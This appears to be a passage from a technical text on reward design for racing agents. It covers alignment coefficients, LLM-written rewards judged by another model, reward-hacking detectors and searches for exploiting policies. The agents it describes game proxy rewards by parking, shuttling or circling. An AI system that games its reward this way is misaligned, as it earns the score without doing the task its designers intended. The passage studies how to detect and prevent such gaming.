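*CaRL* found only by training agents that its more detailed CARLA reward made cars stand still. A designer can often find such a fault with less work by calculating, before training, how much reward a parked car would get. Other faults appear only during or after training, and some are easier to fix by changing the training problem than by changing the reward formula.

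### Scoring a few runs by hand

Suppose a team wants to check a reward for a physical car that drives alone. The car earns 1 point per metre of progress along the centre line and loses 100 points if it crashes. A crash ends the attempt, which otherwise lasts 50 seconds.

The team imagines five runs and ranks them before calculating any returns. A clean run at 20 metres a second is best, and a run that gains an extra 60 metres by cutting a corner is second. A parked car and a car that drives back and forth tie for third because they are equally useless. A crash halfway through is worst because it damages the car. The table compares this ranking with the undiscounted returns under the original reward and two variations.

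| Run | Team's rank | Signed progress, crash −100 | Absolute progress, crash −100 | Signed progress, crash −600, corner cut −100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Corner cut | 2 | 1,060 | 1,060 | 960 |
| Parked | 3 (tie) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Back and forth at 10 m/s | 3 (tie) | 0 | 500 | 0 |
| Crash after 25 seconds | 5 | 400 | 400 | −100 |

The original reward ranks the corner cut above the clean run and the crash above the parked car. Larger penalties fix both errors.

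Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn this kind of comparison into a single number, the trajectory alignment coefficient:

σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs of runs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

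Five runs make ten pairs. The original reward orders six correctly and three incorrectly, and the last pair is tied in both rankings, so σ = 3/9, or 0.33. The reward with larger penalties scores 1. The absolute-value version scores 5/√90, or 0.53, which is higher than the original even though it rewards a car for driving back and forth without making progress. It orders one more pair correctly because driving back and forth now earns more than crashing. The coefficient doesn't measure how serious each error is, so a designer also needs to look at the pairs on which the rankings disagree.

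The ranking can also include gambles. In an example from Muslimani and colleagues, a successful trip returns 10 points, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A person would rank these three in the same order, so the reward scores 1. They then add a car that succeeds 90% of the time and crashes otherwise. Its average return is 4, which ranks it above the parked car, but most people would rather leave the car parked. The two rankings now agree on five of the six pairs, and the score falls to 0.67. The crash penalty would have to exceed 90 points for the parked car to rank higher.

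The repaired racing reward has the same weakness. A slow, clean run at 16 metres a second earns 800 points, while a fast car that crashes halfway through one run in ten averages 890. A team that prefers the slow car would need a crash penalty above 1,500 points.

The coefficient can be calculated without knowing the correct reward. Multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number leaves it unchanged. Potential-based shaping also leaves it unchanged in a task that never ends, provided that the runs in each comparison start from the same distribution of states. This condition matters because, with progress as the potential, shaping would subtract more from the return of a run that starts halfway round the track than from that of a run that starts at the line.

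### How much the score helps designers

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient on Hungry Thirsty, a small grid game where an agent must quench its thirst before it can eat. Scores based on 12 ranked runs correlated strongly with scores based on 1,200. They recommend choosing runs that differ visibly, for example from agents partly trained on different rewards.

Eleven reinforcement learning practitioners then chose between pairs of rewards for the game. They picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time without the coefficient and 93% of the time with it. But the "expert" ranking used to compute the coefficient came from the game's true score, so it was more reliable than a real expert's would be.

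Writing a reward is harder than choosing one. In a follow-up study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. Agents trained on the final rewards touched down on the landing pad 63% of the time if the designer had seen the coefficient and 20% if not. Each group had only five or six people, and results varied widely within both. Agents trained on the game's standard reward landed on the pad 100% of the time, so the coefficient helped people but didn't reliably lead them to a good reward. It also saved little work, since participants adjusted the weights 44 times on average with it and 50 times without it.

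### Rewards that suit only one learner

The usual next step is to train an agent, watch it and adjust the reward. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 experts, and 92% said they had designed their latest reward by trial and error. Trial and error can catch behaviour that nobody thought to score by hand. However, it tests the reward with one learning algorithm and one set of training settings, and a reward that works well with those may fail with others.

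Booth and colleagues measured this in the game Hungry Thirsty, where a reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They trained agents on 5,196 such rewards and ranked the rewards by how long the agents stayed fed. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking was almost unrelated to the old one, with a rank correlation of 0.07 (1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation). Changing the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the agent's estimates, gave a correlation of 0.11.

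Many of those 5,196 rewards were arbitrary combinations that no designer would choose. The group also tested four learning algorithms on 107 rewards written by experts, and the correlations between algorithms were still only −0.08 to 0.25. With one of these rewards, one algorithm averaged 232,055 fed steps over training and another averaged 107 fed steps.

Racing rewards may be less sensitive than this, but the late-braking example shows that the discount factor can matter for them too. Before attributing good or bad results to the reward, a team could retrain with a second algorithm or discount factor.

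The group also gave 30 people with reinforcement learning experience an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the game. For 53% of them, the best policy under the submitted reward failed the task in at least some layouts of food and water. One participant assigned these values:

- hungry and thirsty: −1
- hungry but not thirsty: 0.3
- fed but thirsty: −0.35
- fed and not thirsty: 1

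The best policy under these values, which look sensible individually, is to stay at the water and drink forever, because the agent collects 0.3 points at nearly every step there and would risk becoming thirsty on the way to the food. Most participants (83%) rated states one at a time like this, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time. Roach's summed driving reward has the same flaw.

The study counted participants as having overfitted if, with at least one of three standard algorithms, a reward they had discarded did much better than the one they submitted. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts, 68% had overfitted by this definition. The definition is broad, since one such result, from any discarded reward with any of the algorithms, was enough.

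Booth and colleagues advise defining two rewards, one that specifies the task and one that designers can tune freely for training. The task reward stays fixed when the algorithm changes, which makes comparisons between algorithms fairer.

### Language models that write the reward

Sony AI automated the cycle of training, watching and adjusting. Ma and colleagues gave a language model, GPT-4o, a one-sentence goal for Gran Turismo 7: to win races while obeying the rules and showing good sportsmanship. The model also received the names and descriptions of the variables that the game provides, but no code for the game's physics. Each of four rounds then worked as follows:

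1. GPT-4o writes ten rewards as computer code, each a weighted sum of simpler terms. If the code doesn't run, the model corrects it.
2. The program calculates an alignment coefficient for each reward, using preferences from earlier rounds, and keeps the best five.
3. It trains an agent on each of the five for a fifth of the usual training time.
4. GPT-4.1, a model that can process images, compares the agents two at a time, using video and driving data from the first lap or first three minutes.
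5. A person watches the winning agent and writes comments, which go into the prompt for the next round.

A new agent then trains with the final reward for the full time. The search takes as much training as four complete GT Sophy agents, or about 40 days on one set of machines.

The group tested the agents in four-lap races at Lago Maggiore, where each agent started last of 20 cars. An agent counted as valid only if it spent no more time in contact with other cars or off the track than the worst of five GT Sophy agents. The group ran each version of the system ten times.

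| System | Valid agents | Better average finish than GT Sophy | Best agent's average distance behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 243 m |
| One reward per round, with human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 269 m |
| Full system, with a model's comments in place of a person's | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 320 m |
| GT Sophy, with its hand-made reward | – | – | 318 m |

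An experienced human player averaged 549 metres behind the leader. The full system's best reward is competitive with the hand-made one, but seven of its ten runs didn't beat GT Sophy. The test also covered only one car and one track.

The 200 rewards the group examined were fairly conventional. All of them included terms for progress, collisions and track limits. More than half also rewarded staying near the centre line, which had kept Jaritz and colleagues' rally cars off the racing line.

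### Does the judge become a new proxy?

The group checked the judge by asking ten people familiar with the game to compare some of the same agents. GPT-4.1 agreed with them on 74% of comparisons, close to the 79% on which people agreed with each other. Its agreement fell to 63% when it had only the video and no driving data. Newer models may do better, but disagreements between people limit how far agreement can rise.

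The judge is a proxy, because the system selects agents by the judge's choices and the judge sees only part of a race. So an agent that drove cleanly for a lap and then began to ram opponents could win the comparison. The selection pressure is mild, though, since the judge picks one agent out of five in each round.

The risk is clearer in the runs without human comments, where the same judge chose between agents but a language model also wrote the comments that guided the next rewards. Most of the final agents from these runs spent too long in contact with other cars or off the track. Four short sets of comments from a person were apparently enough to prevent this. Contact time and time off the track, which exposed the problem, are only rough measures of sportsmanship.

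The alignment filter probably contributed little. Each round produced ten preferences, so the filter had no preferences to work with in the first round and only 30 in the last. Ma and colleagues found that it took about 100 preferences for the coefficient to predict clearly better than chance which of two trained agents the judge would prefer. Racing teams may therefore need more comparisons than the Hungry Thirsty results suggest.

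They also adjusted the weights of two of the weaker final rewards until both correlated almost perfectly with the best one. Retraining on one of the adjusted rewards produced better finishing positions but also more collisions. As in the road-traffic experiments, a high correlation on existing driving didn't guarantee the same behaviour after training.

### Learning the weights from preferences

In their 2026 study, Muslimani and colleagues had a program adjust the weights itself, so that the reward agreed with as many preferences as possible. The coefficient jumps whenever a pair changes order, which gives a learning algorithm no slope to follow. They therefore replaced it with a smooth version, the average of

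y · tanh(α(G₁ − G₂)),

where G₁ and G₂ are the returns of two runs, y is 1 if the first run is better and −1 if the second is, and α sets how sharply the curve rises. The curve flattens for large differences, so a few pairs that the reward can't fit have little influence. With the standard method, cross-entropy, the loss keeps growing for such pairs.

For solo racing in Gran Turismo, the group used 1,429 comparisons, each between two runs by the game's built-in drivers, with the faster run preferred. The program could change only the reward's weight on progress.

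| Reward | Progress weight | Average lap at Sarthe, 552 cars | Cars that failed to complete a lap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 1.0 | 276.0 s | 5.0 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.5 | 277.7 s | 11.0 |
| Smooth coefficient | 7.0 | 270.7 s | 1.2 |

Raising the progress weight to 7 while the other weights stayed fixed reduced every penalty to a seventh of its former size relative to progress. This made the cars faster, but the preferences were based only on lap times, so they didn't show how much clean driving should count.

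The group also tried to produce aggressive driving. The program learned a weight of almost zero for collisions and raised the overtaking weight from 0.5 to 2.7. The agents hit other cars and left the track more often than agents trained on the default reward, but they didn't attempt significantly more overtakes or finish significantly higher. A reward can match the preferences in its training data and still fail to produce a result the designer expected.

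### Comparing the proxy with the true result

After training, a team can report the proxy return and the true result separately, as Knox and colleagues recommend for shaped rewards. If the proxy return rises while lap times or crashes get worse, the reward is probably at fault. If the proxy return and the true result are both poor, the agent may not have learned.

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) automated this comparison in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*. One of their six detectors raises an alarm when the ratio of proxy reward to true reward moves too far from its normal value, and another when the correlation between the two drops by more than 0.5. The other four check for odd reward patterns, unusual sequences of actions, implausible scores and interference with the reward calculation.

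The detectors were tested on 2,156 episodes that experts had labelled, mostly from Atari games, simulated robots and grid worlds. Reward hacking occurred in 21.3% of these episodes. The detectors found 81.7% of the cases, and 78.4% of their alarms were correct. At these rates, they would find about 174 cases in 1,000 episodes, miss 39 and raise 48 false alarms. The paper also gives figures for another 13,091 episodes, but those figures are much weaker evidence because the labels came from the detectors themselves.

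This method needs a true objective that a program can measure. In solo racing, lap time and crashes are close enough to that objective, but in races against people, nobody has a reliable measure of sportsmanship, so the two main detectors would have nothing to compare the proxy with.

In January 2026 the group revised the paper under a new title, *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*. The evaluator is whatever produces the score. A simple stress test for a racing game changes something that shouldn't matter to a car or boat that races as intended. In CoastRunners, for example, making the targets reappear more slowly would lower the circling boat's score but barely affect a boat that completed the course. A team could also make the walls in a simulator rougher and see which cars lose time.

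### Searching for exploits near a good driver

These tests examine existing agents. Slightly changing the network weights of an agent that races well might produce one that earns the same reward by exploiting the reward function. *Traversing the Solution Space of Neural Networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (Huang, Ostrow and colleagues, 2026) searched for such agents in the boat race on eight squares.

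They first trained ten agents on the true objective, net clockwise progress, and all ten learned to sail round the ring. From there, the method changed each network's weights in small steps, aiming to make the agent act as differently as possible while keeping the proxy return the same. It estimated the proxy return from recorded decisions with the average of

A · π_new(a|s) / π_old(a|s),

where A measures how much better than usual action a turned out in situation s, and the fraction compares how likely the new and old policies are to choose it.

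The method finds safe directions for a step using the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the estimated return curves as the weights change. Many directions are nearly flat, so a small step along them barely affects it. The estimate becomes less accurate as the agent changes, so the program regularly records new episodes and recalculates the flat directions.

The three agents that changed most from their starting points had all switched to stepping on and off a single arrow, and their net progress had fallen to zero. Only the proxy determined what the search preserved, so the search could expose a flaw even if nobody could calculate the true return. Someone would still have to watch the resulting agents and recognise the problem.

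The boat race suits this method unusually well because sailing and shuttling earn exactly the same reward. The search isn't designed to find exploits that earn much more than normal driving, as circling did in CoastRunners, and it explores only near its starting point. If three searches in ten find an exploit, a designer who runs one search will miss it 70% of the time, and one who runs five will still miss it about 17% of the time. Finding nothing is therefore weak evidence that a reward is safe.

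### Setting a limit on crashes

When no crash penalty gives acceptable driving, a designer can remove it from the reward and set a limit instead. The agent then maximises progress subject to

average number of crashes per lap ≤ d.

Many algorithms handle this by maximising

progress − λ · (crashes per lap − d)

and adjusting λ during training. While the car crashes too often, λ rises, and once the car is within the limit, λ falls. The program thus finds a penalty weight itself, and the designer chooses a crash rate, which is easier to discuss with a racing team.

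Suppose a car can drive in three ways:

| Style | Lap time | Laps with a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 60 s | 1% |
| Brisk | 57 s | 4% |
| Flat out | 55 s | 12% |

Of the three driving styles, brisk driving is the fastest that meets a 5% limit. To get the same choice from a fixed penalty, the designer would have to set it between 25 and 100 seconds per crash, and that range would shift as the car improved.

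But the agent isn't penalized for crashes below the limit. It could drive flat out on one lap in eight and briskly on the rest, which would reach the 5% limit and cut the average lap to 56.75 seconds. A limit also doesn't solve the parked-car problem, because the crash penalty λ can rise faster than a new agent improves.

Racing results so far are not very encouraging, since the constrained agents in the simulated Formula One environment completed no stage of the hardest level. A limit on contact between cars would also not determine which car was to blame for a collision.

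### Letting the extra rewards fade

A designer can also keep a helpful but distorting reward at the start of training and then phase it out:

r = true reward + w · shaping reward,

where w falls from 1 to 0. When w reaches zero, the best policies are those of the true reward, even if the shaping wasn't potential-based. The growing crash penalty that Knox and colleagues propose works on the same principle.

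When a shaping reward is gradually removed, the agent still needs time to learn after the distortion has become small. Suppose the true reward deducts 1 point per second, and the shaping reward deducts 0.5 points for every second away from the centre line, multiplied by a weight w that falls from 1 to 0 during training. A racing line saves 2 seconds a lap but spends 20 seconds away from the centre. It gains 2 points and loses 10w, so it is the better choice only when w is below 0.2. If w falls steadily, the agent has a reason to learn the racing line only in the last fifth of that period, and by then it may have stopped exploring.

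The fastest championship drone in *MonoRace* may be an example from racing, because its network apparently started training with a progress reward and finished without one.

A team could also raise the discount factor during training to avoid late braking. It could start at 0.99, where credit assignment is easier, and move towards 0.999 once the car completes laps reliably. However, Booth and colleagues' results suggest that a reward that worked well at 0.99 might need new weights at 0.999.
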